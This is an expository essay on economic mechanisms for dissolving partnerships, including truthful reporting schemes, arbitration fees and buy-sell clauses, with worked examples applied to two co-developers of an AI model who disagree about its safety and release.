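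If A's test fails, there is a 68% chance that B's test failed too, because both partners tested the same model. A therefore expects to win 0.05 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.018 on this bet if it reports the fail, and to lose 0.018 if it claims a pass. Claiming a pass would also lead to a release if B's test passed, which is worth 0.32 × 0.10 = 0.032 to A. Lying thus earns A 0.014 overall, less than the 0.018 it earns by being honest. B is honest too, because a lie would gain it 0.036 on the bet but lose it at least 0.32 through a worse decision. The partners now earn the full 0.564. A gets 0.322 and B gets 0.242, compared with 0.32 and 0.10 without the contract.

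The bet works because both tests concern the same fact, so each report partly checks the other. But B's test can't check A's claim about what A would earn by using the model in its own products. Economists have mostly studied payments that bring out private values like these earnings.

### Truth-telling, participation and budget

A mechanism is a rule that turns the partners' reports into a decision and a set of payments. Economists call it efficient if the decision always maximises the partners' joint value. They usually add three conditions:

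- Truth-telling, or incentive compatibility: each partner does best by reporting what it knows.
- Participation, or individual rationality: each partner expects to do at least as well as it would by refusing to take part.
- Budget balance: the payments need no outside money.

Each condition has a stricter and a looser version. Honesty may be a partner's best choice whatever the other partner says, or only if the other partner is honest too. The payments may balance in every case or only on average. A partner may be willing to take part even after it learns its private information, or only before. The bet satisfies only the looser participation condition, because A would refuse to sign once its test had failed. At that point, A expects 0.018 under the contract and 0.032 without it.

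Real partners haggle, but the revelation principle lets economists study only mechanisms in which partners report what they know. If some form of haggling led to an efficient outcome, a mediator could reach the same outcome by asking both partners for their information and making the moves they would have made themselves. Neither partner would have a reason to lie to the mediator. So if no truthful reporting scheme meets the conditions, no form of bargaining does either.

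### One owner and one buyer

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one party owns the whole asset and another may want to buy it, no mechanism is fully efficient, truthful, voluntary and budget-balanced at once (as summarised in Blumrosen and Dobzinski, *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, 2018). The theorem applies only if the two parties' values are independent and neither party can be certain who values the asset more.

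Suppose A holds all the rights to a model and B may buy them. Each party's value for the rights is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that party knows it. A mediator can get both to report their values honestly by arranging a sale whenever B's reported value is higher, with B paying A's reported value and A receiving B's. If A's value is 0.3 and B's is 0.8, B pays 0.3 and A receives 0.8. Neither gains by lying, because its report affects whether the sale happens but not the price it pays or receives. But the mediator has to cover the 0.5 difference, which is the entire gain from the sale. Its average loss over all possible values is 1/6.

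The mediator can't recover this loss with an entry fee. An owner whose value is close to 1 almost never sells, and a buyer whose value is close to 0 almost never buys, so neither would pay to take part. Different payments wouldn't help either, because all truthful mechanisms that make the same decisions give each party the same expected payment, apart from a fixed sum. Every efficient mechanism here therefore loses at least 1/6 on average.

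Without a subsidy, the parties must give up some deals that would benefit both. The owner asks for more than its true valuation and the buyer offers less than its own, so they sometimes fail to agree.

### Why near-equal shares help

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, reached a more hopeful result for assets with several owners. In their model, the partners' values are private and drawn independently from the same distribution, and efficiency means giving the asset to the partner who values it most. They proved that the partners can do this without outside money if none of them owns too large a share. They also constructed a bidding game that produces the efficient outcome whenever this is possible.

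A simple auction shows why. Two equal partners have values for an asset spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each submits a sealed bid for the whole asset, and the higher bidder takes it over and pays the other partner half the average of the two bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value *θ* bids 1/6 + 2*θ*/3. A partner with a value of 0 expects to sell, so it overstates its value and bids 0.17, while a partner with a value of 1 expects to buy, so it bids only 0.83. A partner with a value of 0.5 is equally likely to buy or sell, and it bids its true value.

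The partners usually don't bid their true values, but the one who values the asset more always bids higher and so gets it. A partner with a value of 0.5 gains least from the auction, but still expects 0.29, compared with 0.25 from keeping its half. All the money stays between the partners.

In this example, a mediator could collect at most 0.083 more in fees from the partners, on average, than it would need to pay in subsidies. This margin shrinks as the shares become less equal and disappears when one partner owns about 79%. At 100%, the mediator loses 1/6, as in the sale between an owner and a buyer. A partner with a very large share knows it will probably be the seller, so it has little reason to restrain its demands.

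Equal shares are not always best. *Efficient Resolution of Partnership Disputes* (Fershtman and Szabadi, 2020) cites Schweizer's proof that some division of shares permits efficient dissolution even if the partners' values come from different distributions. *Optimal Structure and Dissolution of Partnerships* (Loertscher and Wasser, 2019) finds that when these distributions differ, the best shares are typically unequal, and in some cases it is best to give the strongest partner no share. Two co-developers may therefore make a later separation harder if they divide the rights equally even though one is far more likely to want to run the model alone.

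### When one partner's information matters to both

These results can fail if values are interdependent, as they are when the partners' private information is evidence about safety. Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu showed in 2003 that if the interdependence is positive and strong enough, there may be no division of shares that allows efficient dissolution.

To see how this happens, suppose each partner has a private signal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The asset is worth a partner's own signal plus *a* times the other's signal, where *a* is at least 0 and less than 1. The efficient owner is still the partner with the higher signal, and the asset is worth 2/3 + *a*/3 on average in its hands. With equal shares, a mechanism has to leave the partners at least 7/12 + *a*/2 between them to keep them honest and willing to take part. The money left over is the difference:

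(2/3 + *a*/3) − (7/12 + *a*/2) = 1/12 − *a*/6

This is positive if *a* is below 1/2 and negative if it is above 1/2. Unequal shares only make it smaller.

The reason is a version of the winner's curse. Consider a partner with a signal of 0.5. If it ends up buying, the other partner's signal was below 0.5, and averages 0.25. If it ends up selling, the other's signal was above 0.5, and averages 0.75. So it buys when the asset is worth less than it had thought, and sells when its share is worth more than it had thought. It needs extra compensation for both risks, and when *a* is large, the gains from choosing the right owner can't cover that compensation. If good news for one partner were bad news for the other, *a* would be negative and dissolution would become easier.

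Moldovanu's survey of this research, *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, draws a similar contrast. With private values, the main obstacle to an efficient deal is inequality in the partners' initial shares, whereas with interdependent values, differences in what the partners know play a major role.

For co-developers, forecasts of each partner's own sales would have an *a* close to 0, and evidence about safety would have an *a* close to 1. A buyout at a price based on each side's claims is therefore poorly suited to a partnership that mainly disagrees about safety, and such a partnership may also gain little from one. If *a* were exactly 1, the model would be worth the same to both partners, so deciding what to do with it would matter more than deciding who should own it.

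### When staying together may be best

The research described so far assumes the partners should separate. Fershtman, Szabadi and Wasser (2023), in *Efficient resolution of partnership disputes*, drop that assumption, so the mechanism must also determine whether the partnership is worth keeping. Their main result is that efficient resolution is possible only if the partnership has become sufficiently ineffective. The 2020 version by Fershtman and Szabadi includes a worked example.

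Two partners jointly own an asset. Partner 1 could earn *θ*₁ from it as the sole owner, partner 2 could earn *θ*₂, and each knows only its own figure. Under joint ownership the asset is worth *θ*₁ + *θ*₂ − *k*, which they divide according to their shares. The sum reflects what each partner contributes, and *k*, which both partners know, is the damage the dispute does to their work together. They should stay together if both values are above *k*. Otherwise, the partner with the higher value should take over and compensate the other.

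Suppose *k* is 0.6 and the partners hold equal shares. If the values are 0.7 and 0.8, joint ownership is worth 0.9, more than either partner could earn alone, so they should stay together. If the values are 0.5 and 0.8, joint ownership is worth 0.7, so partner 2, who could earn 0.8 alone, should take over.

Under Fershtman and Szabadi's payment rule, nobody pays if the partners stay together. If one takes over, it pays the departing partner's share of the lower value, but the departing partner receives its share of the higher value. When the values are 0.5 and 0.8, partner 2 pays half of 0.5, or 0.25, and partner 1 receives half of 0.8, or 0.40. An arbitrator has to supply the 0.15 difference.

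Neither partner can gain by lying. Partner 1 could claim a value above 0.6 to keep the partnership going, but it would then get half of 0.7, or 0.35, instead of 0.40. Partner 2 earns 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 by telling the truth. If it claimed a value below 0.5, partner 1 would take over and partner 2 would receive only 0.25. Removing the incentive to lie leaves a gap of 0.15 between the 0.40 that partner 1 receives and the 0.25 that partner 2 pays. A takeover under this rule always leaves a gap equal to half the difference between the two values.

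The arbitrator can cover the gaps by charging both partners a fee before they report. If the values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average subsidy at *k* = 0.6 is 0.156. A partner with a value of 0.5 gains least, and it would pay up to 0.175 to take part. The arbitrator could therefore collect up to 0.35 from the two partners, more than twice the average subsidy. This means the dispute can be resolved efficiently despite the gap of 0.15 in the example.

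Suppose the arbitrator charges each partner 0.078, just enough to break even on average. With values of 0.5 and 0.8, partner 1 ends up with 0.322, less than the 0.35 it would have had without arbitration. Partner 1 was still right to take part, because it didn't know partner 2's value when it paid the fee. With values of 0.7 and 0.8, the partners pay the arbitrator 0.156 just to learn that they should carry on as before. Fershtman and Szabadi show that if the partners are unsure whether they should separate, an efficient mechanism can't balance its budget unless they pay something when they stay together.

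### Why mild disputes are the hardest to settle

The comparison between fees and subsidy changes with *k*. For equal shares and evenly spread values, Fershtman and Szabadi's formulas give these figures:

| *k* | Chance that staying together is best | Highest total fees | Average subsidy | Fees minus subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.010 | 0.045 | −0.035 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.040 | 0.081 | −0.041 |
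| 0.3 | 49% | 0.090 | 0.110 | −0.020 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 0.160 | 0.131 | 0.029 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 0.350 | 0.156 | 0.194 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.583 |

Efficient resolution is possible only if *k* is at least about 0.347 or exactly 0. At 0, the partners should never separate, so they have nothing to resolve. As *k* rises from 0, the shortfall grows until *k* reaches about 0.172 and then shrinks.

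As *k* rises, joint ownership becomes less attractive, so the partners will pay more to have the dispute settled. But there are also more cases in which one partner should take over, and each of these needs a subsidy.

When *k* is small, the second effect is stronger. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the values are 0.05 and 0.80. Joint ownership is worth 0.75 and sole ownership by partner 2 is worth 0.80, so a takeover gains only 0.05. Partner 2 pays 0.025 and partner 1 receives 0.40, so the arbitrator must cover a shortfall of 0.375. When a dispute is mild, separation is worthwhile only if one partner's value is very low. The other's value is then usually much higher, which makes the shortfall large. Partners with so little to gain from a settlement won't pay fees high enough to cover that shortfall.

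When *k* is close to 1, raising it further adds only cases in which both values are high and close together. These cases need almost no subsidy, while the fees the partners would accept rise one for one with *k*. If separation were certain to be right, *k* would affect only the fees, and a worse partnership would always be easier to dissolve.

Fershtman and Szabadi prove that for any shares, even equal ones, and any distribution of values, efficient resolution is impossible for some range of *k* just above 0. They extend the result to a broad class of partnerships whose joint value isn't a simple sum. Unequal shares can do less harm here than in a sale by a sole owner, because even the majority partner is stuck in a damaged partnership until the partners settle, so it will pay for a settlement. At *k* = 0.6, partners with 90% and 10% would accept total fees of 0.235, well above the subsidy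 of 0.156.

When efficient resolution is impossible, the partners could still stay together whatever their values are. At *k* = 0.2 this would earn them 0.80 on average, compared with 0.837 under the best decisions, a loss of about 4%. At the threshold of 0.347 the loss is about 14%. Partners in a mild dispute can therefore expect to stay together sometimes when separating would be more efficient, but in this example the loss is moderate. Fershtman and colleagues (2023) also derive the best achievable mechanism for cases where efficiency is impossible and only one partner has private information.

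### Agreeing on the payments in advance

In the example with *k* = 0.2, a partner whose value turns out to be 0.2 would pay the arbitrator no more than 0.02, and the arbitrator can't charge partners with other values more because it can't tell them apart. Before learning its value, though, each partner expects to gain about 0.059 from the payment rule, so each could pay half of the average subsidy, about 0.041, and still come out ahead. If both sign and pay at that stage, the arbitrator breaks even on average and the partners always make the efficient decision.

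The same calculation works for every *k* in the example, because efficient decisions raise the partners' joint value on average, and partners who don't yet know their values can share that gain through a fixed payment. But Fershtman and Szabadi consider disputes caused by unforeseen events, such as a falling-out, a new competitor or the death of a partner. Partners can't price an event they haven't imagined, so they can only commit to a general procedure, and the contract has to bind a partner that later learns it would be better off refusing to follow it.

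An arbitrator that breaks even on average may still face a large bill in one case. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, study how small the largest possible bill can be when honesty must be each party's best policy whatever the others report. In the sale between A and B, the largest loss is 1, which occurs when the owner's value is 0 and the buyer's is 1. Le and colleagues reduce the largest loss to 1/4, while the average loss stays at 1/6.

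Each party's fee depends on the other's report. The buyer's fee is the amount by which the owner's reported value falls below 0.5, minus 0.125, so the buyer receives 0.125 if that value is above 0.5. The owner's fee is the amount by which the buyer's reported value exceeds 0.5, also minus 0.125. In the worst case, each pays 0.375, which reduces the bill from 1 to 0.25. Both parties remain willing to take part because each fee averages zero, and they remain honest because neither can influence its own fee.

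Le and colleagues extend the method to partnerships that ought to dissolve. For two equal partners with evenly spread values, their formula gives a worst-case bill of zero, even if the partners know their own values when they decide whether to take part. With shares of about 79% and 21%, the payments can balance on average, but somebody has to keep a reserve of about 0.083 for the worst case.

Le and colleagues prove that if partners commit before they learn their values, and those values come from the same distribution, they can always dissolve efficiently without outside money. This holds whatever their shares, even if one partner owns everything, and confirms a 2025 result by Jagadeesan and Tordjman. The proof covers private values and assumes that dissolution is efficient, so it doesn't establish whether partners should separate. But like the bet on test results, it supports advising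 co-developers to agree on the payments before either has private information.

A mechanism of this kind sometimes collects more than it pays out. The partners could give the surplus to somebody who has no part in the decision, because if they split it between themselves, each would adjust its report to make the surplus larger. They could instead use payments that always balance between the two of them, but then each would have a reason to be honest only if it expected the other to be honest.

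### Simple prices that usually come close

Most of these mechanisms require somebody to know how the partners' values are distributed, which is hard to know for a new kind of model. Blumrosen and Dobzinski study a much simpler method, in which somebody sets a price in advance and the sale goes ahead only if both sides accept it. Each side then does best by answering honestly, nobody trades at a loss, and the seller receives everything the buyer pays.

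In the example of A and B, a price of 0.5 leads to a sale when A's value is below 0.5 and B's is above it, which happens a quarter of the time. Across all cases, the asset is worth an average of 0.625 to whoever ends up with it, which is 94% of the 0.667 it would be worth if it always went to the partner who valued it more. Blumrosen and Dobzinski prove that for any pair of distributions, some price achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value. They cite a proof that no method with the same strict properties can guarantee more than about 74%.

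Setting the price at the median of the seller's possible values guarantees at least half of the optimum and requires no other information. The buyer's median gives no such guarantee. For example, suppose the model is worth 1 to its owner, and the buyer's value is enormous slightly less than half the time and tiny otherwise. The buyer's median is then tiny, so the owner rejects that price and the partners lose the enormous gain.

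Blumrosen and Dobzinski also show how to turn any method for one buyer and one seller into a method for dissolving a partnership, with the same guarantee whatever the partners' shares. Sole ownership is therefore the hardest case. They add in *Reallocation Mechanisms* (2018) that when shares are close to equal, a method that uses no information about the distributions approaches full efficiency as the number of partners grows. This would help a large consortium more than it would help two co-developers.

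The percentages are less reassuring than they look, because they include the value that the owner already had. If a model is worth 0.95 to A and 1 to B, a price that prevents the sale still achieves 95% of the optimum but loses the entire gain from trade. Partners that already own a working model care mainly about that gain. In the example with evenly spread values, the price of 0.5 captures 75% of the gain, but Blumrosen and Dobzinski show that no method of this type can guarantee any fixed fraction of it for all distributions.

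### How well a shared model fits the theory

Fershtman and Szabadi assume that only one party can have the asset after a separation. Their examples include a restaurant with an established reputation and a technology that nobody else may legally replicate. They exclude cases like two doctors who share a practice, because each could open a new one. Co-developers of a model resemble the doctors if each can leave with a copy of the weights. The theorem fits better if the contract lets only one developer keep the model and each can tell whether the other has complied.

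The theorem also assumes that the partners' information is independent, but test results on the same model are correlated. In the running example, if A's test passes, the chance that B's test passed rises from 50% to 68%. The impossibility results therefore don't apply to the test results alone, and the bet of 0.05 shows that payments can reveal them. But the partners have to know roughly how often their tests should agree. If both rely on the same misleading benchmark, their reports will match when both are wrong, and the bet will reward the shared mistake. A partner's expected profits from its own products are closer to independent, as the theorem requires, and no bet on matching reports would reveal them.

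The theory is harder to apply to a dispute that involves both kinds of information. In Fershtman and Szabadi's model, one partner's information affects the value of joint ownership but not what the other could earn alone. A failed safety test would lower both values. Nobody appears to have analyzed this combination for a shared AI model, but Fieseler and colleagues' result suggests that it would make an efficient settlement harder to reach.

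Some partners may also lack the money for these payments. The theory assumes that partners can pay whatever the mechanism requires and care only about their average payoff. A small laboratory might value the model most and still be unable to buy out a large cloud company. A larger initial share would help the laboratory, because it would have less to buy.

Finally, the theorem assumes that a partner that gives up its share has no further interest in the asset, and that nobody outside the partnership is affected. In the example with values of 0.5 and 0.8, partner 2 should take over because the asset is worth 0.8 to it alone and 0.7 to the two together. But the takeover would be a mistake if partner 2 then released the model and caused partner 1 or the public an expected loss of more than 0.10 that joint ownership would have prevented. The takeover would still happen under the payment rule,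 because the partners report only what they would earn.

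## Does a forced buyout clause break the deadlock efficiently?

Under a buy-sell clause, one partner names a price for half of the asset, and the other must buy or sell at that price. One partner leaves with cash and the other owns the whole asset. Unlike most of the payments described so far, this doesn't require a mediator, a formula or a reserve of outside money.

In an example from Landeo and Spier, two partners own equal halves of a company that is worth $400 million while they are deadlocked and $500 million to either of them alone. Both partners know these figures and can afford to buy. One names a price for a half share, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. The proposer does best by naming $250 million. At $225 million, the other partner buys and keeps $275 million after paying, which leaves the proposer with $225 million. At $275 million, the other partner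 sells, and the proposer again ends up with $225 million. The US judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the risk of ending up on either side of the deal "keeps the first mover honest".

The clause can help even if nobody uses it. Without it, each owner would accept as little as $200 million for its half and pay as much as $300 million for the other's, which leaves a $100 million range to haggle over. With it, neither will settle for less than $250 million. The clause also helps if one owner is so bitter that it rejects any deal that benefits the other, because the other owner can start the buyout alone.

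Bitterness between owners can still obstruct a buyout. In *Decker v. Decker*, a Wisconsin case that Landeo and Spier describe, one of two brothers named a price almost three times the value of the other's stake. When the other agreed to sell, the first refused to pay, and the court eventually ordered him to sell his own stake at market value.

### When only one partner knows the value

In *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009), two partners jointly own an asset worth *x* to each of them, but only one knows *x*. Either partner could raise the value to *x* + *a* by owning the asset alone, and both know the surplus *a*. A coin toss decides which partner makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

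If the contract compels one partner to make a buy-sell offer, joint ownership always ends, because the other partner gains by either buying or selling. When the partners have equal shares and the informed one makes the offer, it names half of *x* + *a* in equilibrium. The uninformed partner is indifferent between buying and selling at this price, and the two share the surplus equally. When the uninformed partner makes the offer, it must base its price on the median value. The informed partner then buys if the asset is worth more than the median and sells if it is worth less. The uninformed partner does badly in both cases, but the partners together still gain the full surplus.

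Most contracts make the clause optional, so a partner can instead offer only to buy or only to sell. If the other refuses, joint ownership continues. Suppose both partners know that an asset is worth nothing under joint ownership and $2 to a sole owner. The best buy-sell price gives each of them $1. But a partner that offers a penny for the other's half can expect nearly the whole $2, since the other would otherwise get nothing. The clause is good for the two partners together, but a proposer earns more by not using it.

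Brooks and colleagues prove that the uninformed partner never uses an optional clause, however large the surplus. The informed partner uses it only for intermediate values of *x*, and only if the surplus is fairly small. This is because an informed partner is tempted to exaggerate the value when selling and understate it when buying, so the other partner protects itself by more often refusing offers to sell at high prices or buy at low ones.

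If *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the partners have equal shares, it accepts the two kinds of offer with these probabilities:

- an offer to sell: *e*^(−*x*/2*a*)
- an offer to buy: *e*^(−(1−*x*)/2*a*)

An offer to sell almost always succeeds when *x* is close to 0, and an offer to buy almost always succeeds when *x* is close to 1. In between, both may fail more than half the time, and the informed partner does better by using the clause, which guarantees it half the surplus. It uses the clause when *x* is between 0.14 and 0.86 if *a* is 0.1, and between 0.42 and 0.58 if *a* is 0.3. If *a* is above about 0.36, the informed partner never uses the clause. At *a* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.5, it makes a simple offer that fails 39% of the time, even though separating would double the value of the asset.

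### An offer that fails when the asset is valuable

Brooks and colleagues also give an example with two possible values. Under joint ownership, the asset is worth 150 with probability 3/4 and 400 with probability 1/4. Sole ownership adds 100. The table shows an uninformed partner's expected payoff from various offers. Where the other partner would refuse, the figure is half the value under joint ownership.

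| Offer by the uninformed partner | Payoff if the value is 150 | Payoff if the value is 400 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the other half for 75 | 175 | 200 (refused) | 181.25 |
| Sell its own half for 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Sell its own half for 300 | 75 (refused) | 300 | 131.25 |
| Buy-sell at 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Buy the other half for 200 | 50 | 300 | 112.50 |
| No offer | 75 | 200 | 106.25 |
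| Buy-sell at 250 | 0 | 250 | 62.50 |

The uninformed partner does best by offering 75 for the other half. This is just enough if the value is 150, but the informed partner refuses if the value is 400, because its half is then worth 200. The partners fail to separate a quarter of the time and lose 25 on average. Offering to sell for 175 would always succeed, and the uninformed partner would earn only 6.25 less. It prefers the riskier offer because the other partner bears most of the loss when it fails.

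If the high value were more likely than the low one, the uninformed partner would do best to offer to sell its half for 300, and the deal would fail when the value was low. An informed proposer avoids this failure in the example by offering to sell for 175 when the value is low and to buy for 200 when it is high. The other partner can safely accept both offers.

### Do people avoid the clause in practice?

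Brooks and colleagues tested the example on 116 students at the University of Alberta, who played 16 rounds for money with anonymous partners. The proposer chose one of six prices and offered to buy, offered to sell or made a buy-sell offer. The researchers moved the predicted prices by 30 to leave the other player some of the surplus, because people in earlier experiments had often rejected very unequal offers. The table shows how often the pairs stayed in joint ownership.

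| Who knew the value | Value of 150 | Value of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 14% | 16% |
| Only the player receiving the offer | 24% | 51% |
| Only the player making the offer | 26% | 39% |

As predicted, the worst result came when an uninformed player made the offer and the value was high. The most common offer in that condition was to buy for 105, and informed players with a valuable asset refused it every time. Players mostly avoided buy-sell offers. Uninformed proposers chose simple offers instead 84% of the time, and when both players knew the value, proposers did so more than 90% of the time.

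But the theory predicted no failures in the other five cells of the table. Even when both players knew the value, 15% of pairs stayed in joint ownership, probably because some players rejected offers they thought unfair. Informed proposers were often greedy. When the value was 400, their most common price was 125, which was far too low for a simple offer to buy. They also made buy-sell offers about a third of the time, although the theory predicted none.

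The effect of shared information is less certain than the table suggests. Pairs in which only one player knew the value failed about 30% of the time, twice as often as pairs in which both players knew it. But in Brooks and colleagues' regressions, the estimated effect is 4 to 6 percentage points, and one of the two estimates is only weakly significant.

Evidence from real contracts is scarce. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey by an American association of real-estate investment trusts. All 33 respondents included buy-sell clauses in their agreements, and 82% said they rarely or never used them. The survey doesn't show whether these partners preferred simple offers, had few serious disputes, or negotiated because the clause encouraged them to.

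A takeover in the beer industry fits the theory more closely. The brewers Carlsberg and Scottish & Newcastle jointly owned Baltic Beverages Holding, which operated in Russia, under a contract with a buy-sell clause. Carlsberg apparently wanted full control, but instead of using the clause it joined Heineken in a bid for Scottish & Newcastle. The venture's chairman complained that Carlsberg hoped to get the venture "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle took Carlsberg to arbitration for breach of contract, and accepted the takeover in April 2008 after months of costly negotiation.

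### Who should name the price?

A compulsory clause would stop partners from avoiding buy-sell offers, but it would still have to specify who names the price. Landeo and Spier recommend that the better-informed partner do so. In the example with values of 150 and 400, an uninformed proposer names the safe price of 125. If the value is high, the informed partner buys and ends up with 375. An informed proposer would name 125 or 250 depending on the value, and the partners would share the value equally.

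Landeo and Spier tested this rule, under which the informed player names the price, on 62 students who had to make buy-sell offers. When the asset was valuable, the players shared it equally 40% of the time if the informed player named the price and 7% if the uninformed player did. When it was not valuable, the figures were 60% and 82%, respectively. Across all rounds, equal shares were somewhat less common when informed players named the price. The stronger evidence for the rule is that uninformed players earned an average of 166 under it, but about 120 when they had to name the price themselves. An equal share would have been worth about 156.

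Contracts usually don't specify which partner must name a price, so each may wait for the other to act. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, tested this with 36 paid students. In one condition the informed player had to name a price, and in the other both players decided at the same time whether to name one. In the second condition, neither did so 24% of the time, and joint ownership continued. Uninformed players' average payoff was 453 in the first condition and 389 in the second.

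The theory allows for several equilibria here, including one in which neither player makes an offer 12% of the time. In that equilibrium, the informed player is usually the one who holds back. In the experiment, the uninformed player held back more often, making no offer 63% of the time, compared with 33% for the informed player. The experiment therefore supports the warning about leaving open who makes the offer better than it supports this explanation of why doing so causes problems.

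Partners often can't know in advance which of them will be better informed when they fall out, but Landeo and Spier argue that courts can find out afterwards, when the facts are clearer. In *Kinzie v. Dells* (2010), a Canadian court said that the party best able to assess the value should normally name the price. It gave the buyer 90 days to raise money, after which the parties would have to put the assets up for sale on the open market.

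US courts rarely order buy-sell offers, but a Delaware court approved one in *Fulk v. Washington Service Associates* (2002). One side had financed the company and the other ran it. A court-appointed custodian expected outsiders to bid less than either side would pay and recommended that the side running the company name the price.

The usual alternatives are appraisals and auctions. An outside appraiser is likely to know less than the owners. In a sealed-bid auction, the uninformed owner has to bid cautiously to avoid overpaying, so its informed rival can win a valuable asset with a low bid.

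The rule for choosing the proposer can also conflict with fairness when one partner is more capable than the other. Suppose the company in the first example is worth $500 million to the more capable partner alone, but only $400 million to the less capable one. If the more capable partner names a price of just over $200 million for a half, the other sells, and the more capable partner keeps nearly $300 million. If the less capable partner names the price, it can get almost $250 million for its half. Fairness therefore favours letting the less capable partner propose, but the more capable partner may also be better informed.

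A compulsory clause can give the asset to the partner who adds less value. Brooks and colleagues analyse an informed partner who can add *a* to the value and an uninformed partner who can add nothing. With equal shares, *x* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.2, their formula implies that the uninformed partner becomes the owner 46% of the time. The partners' combined payoff is still at least as high under a compulsory clause as under an optional one, but neither clause is fully efficient.

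It may be hard to say which co-developer is better informed. A laboratory might know more about an AI model's faults, while a cloud company knows more about its running costs. When each partner has its own safety test, neither matches the fully informed partner in these buyout models.

### When the partners value the asset differently

Buy-sell offers can also go wrong when each partner knows only what the asset is worth to itself. Preston McAfee showed in 1992 that the proposer then has a reason not to name half of its own valuation. Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two partners whose values for the whole asset are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A proposer with value *x* does best to name a price of *x*/4 + 1/8.

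If the proposer values the asset at 0.2, it names a price of 0.175 for a half share, although half the asset is worth only 0.1 to it, because it expects the other partner to value the asset more and buy. But if the other partner values the asset at 0.3, buying would leave that partner with a net 0.125, while selling brings in 0.175. That partner therefore sells, and the asset goes to the partner who values it less.

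This happens in one case out of eight, but only when the two values are fairly close. The average loss is about 0.01, compared with an average value of 0.67 under the best allocation. The sealed-bid auction that Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer proposed would avoid this loss too, but the loss is small enough that the partners might reasonably prefer the simpler procedure. Brooks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal in which compulsory buy-sell offers and auctions were both efficient, contrary to the theory.

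Each partner also has a reason to wait for the other to name a price. In Bauch and Riedel's example, the proposer earns 0.27 on average and the partner who chooses whether to buy or sell earns 0.39. Brooks and colleagues report an argument by de Frutos and Kittsteiner (2008) that a buy-sell clause becomes more efficient if the partners bid to decide who names the price. The payment from this bidding could compensate the partner who takes the worse role, so neither would gain by waiting. However, the inefficiency McAfee describes comes from private values, so the argument is less useful for a dispute about whether a model is safe.

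### Not knowing what the other partner might pay

The price formula assumes that the proposer knows how likely the other partner is to hold each possible valuation. Partners in a new kind of AI model may have little basis for such probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. Bauch and Riedel suppose that the proposer considers a range of probability distributions and chooses the price with the highest worst-case expected payoff.

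Such a proposer can protect itself by naming half its valuation, because it then gets that amount whether the other party buys or sells. In the example with values between 0 and 1, suppose the distribution could be shifted up or down by as much as 0.2. A proposer whose value is between 0.3 and 0.7 names half its value. Proposers with more extreme values still try to profit from their guesses, but less aggressively. A proposer with a value of 0.2, for example, names 0.125 instead of 0.175.

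Ambiguity therefore makes the clause more efficient in this model. If the true distribution is uniform, the asset goes to the partner who values it less only 4.5% of the time, down from 12.5% without ambiguity. If the possible shift is 0.5 or more, the proposer always names half its own value, and the partner who values the asset more always gets it. These results depend on the proposer being very cautious. A proposer that made a confident guess about the distribution would behave as in McAfee's model.

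Ambiguity also discourages partners from starting the process for selfish reasons, since most can expect little more than half their own valuation. Bauch and Riedel consider this an advantage because it prevents partners from separating too early. Brooks and colleagues see reluctance to use the clause as a problem, but they assume that separation is always best. Fershtman and Szabadi's work on mild disputes suggests that a partnership with a minor quarrel may be worth more if it continues. A clause that either partner can use at any time is therefore better suited to serious disputes than to every disagreement about a release.

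A partner who names half of their own valuation is less protected when the partners disagree about safety. Suppose A's test has passed, so A values release at 0.20 and names a price of 0.10. If B buys, A gets 0.10 for certain. If B sells, A owns a model that could be worth much less than 0.20, because B may be selling after a failed test.

### When one partner can't afford to buy

The risk of having to sell cheaply deters a proposer from naming too low a price only if the other partner can afford to buy. In Landeo and Spier's example, a company is worth $500 million to a sole owner, and a rich co-owner names a price of $10 million for half. The other owner would gain $490 million by buying at that price, but has to sell if it can't raise $10 million in time. It then gives up a half that was worth $200 million even during the deadlock.

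A poorer owner can sometimes protect itself by naming a price first. If it names $249 million, the rich owner does better to buy than to sell. But if the rich owner sells out of spite or by mistake, the poorer one can't pay, so the contract has to provide for default. Some contracts let the other owner buy out the defaulting one at a reduced price.

The partners can also write protections into the contract, such as more time to find money, commonly 30 to 60 days, or the right to pay in instalments. In Canada, where courts use buy-sell offers more often, a specialist fund lends to owners who need to respond to one. Courts may intervene if a rich owner has acted unfairly, but partners can't count on it. A New York court upheld a clause despite the owners' unequal wealth, because they hadn't negotiated any protection for the poorer one.

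Time to borrow may help a small laboratory less than it helps the owner of a building. A bank can value a building, but it might need to see confidential test results to assess a loan secured by half of an unreleased model. In a partnership between a laboratory and a large cloud company, the clause would therefore probably favour the cloud company, even if the laboratory had better evidence about the model.

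### More than two owners

A buy-sell offer has no obvious equivalent for a consortium, because a single price doesn't determine which of several partners should buy. *The Multi-BMBY Mechanism* (Danino, Koren and Madmon, 2024) proposes a version for companies that want fewer owners. BMBY, another name for the clause, stands for "buy me out or I will buy you out". Every owner bids a value for the whole asset. The organiser decides in advance how many owners should remain, and the highest bidders, up to that number, buy out the rest. The lowest bid among the buyers sets the price, and the buyers keep their relative shares.

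Suppose four equal owners bid 10, 8, 6 and 4 for the whole asset, and the aim is to keep two of them. The price is 8 for the whole asset, or 2 for each quarter. The bidders of 6 and 4 sell, and the bidder of 10 buys. The bidder of 8 is chosen at random to buy or sell, with equal chances in this case. If it buys, it and the highest bidder each own half, and if it sells, the highest bidder owns everything.

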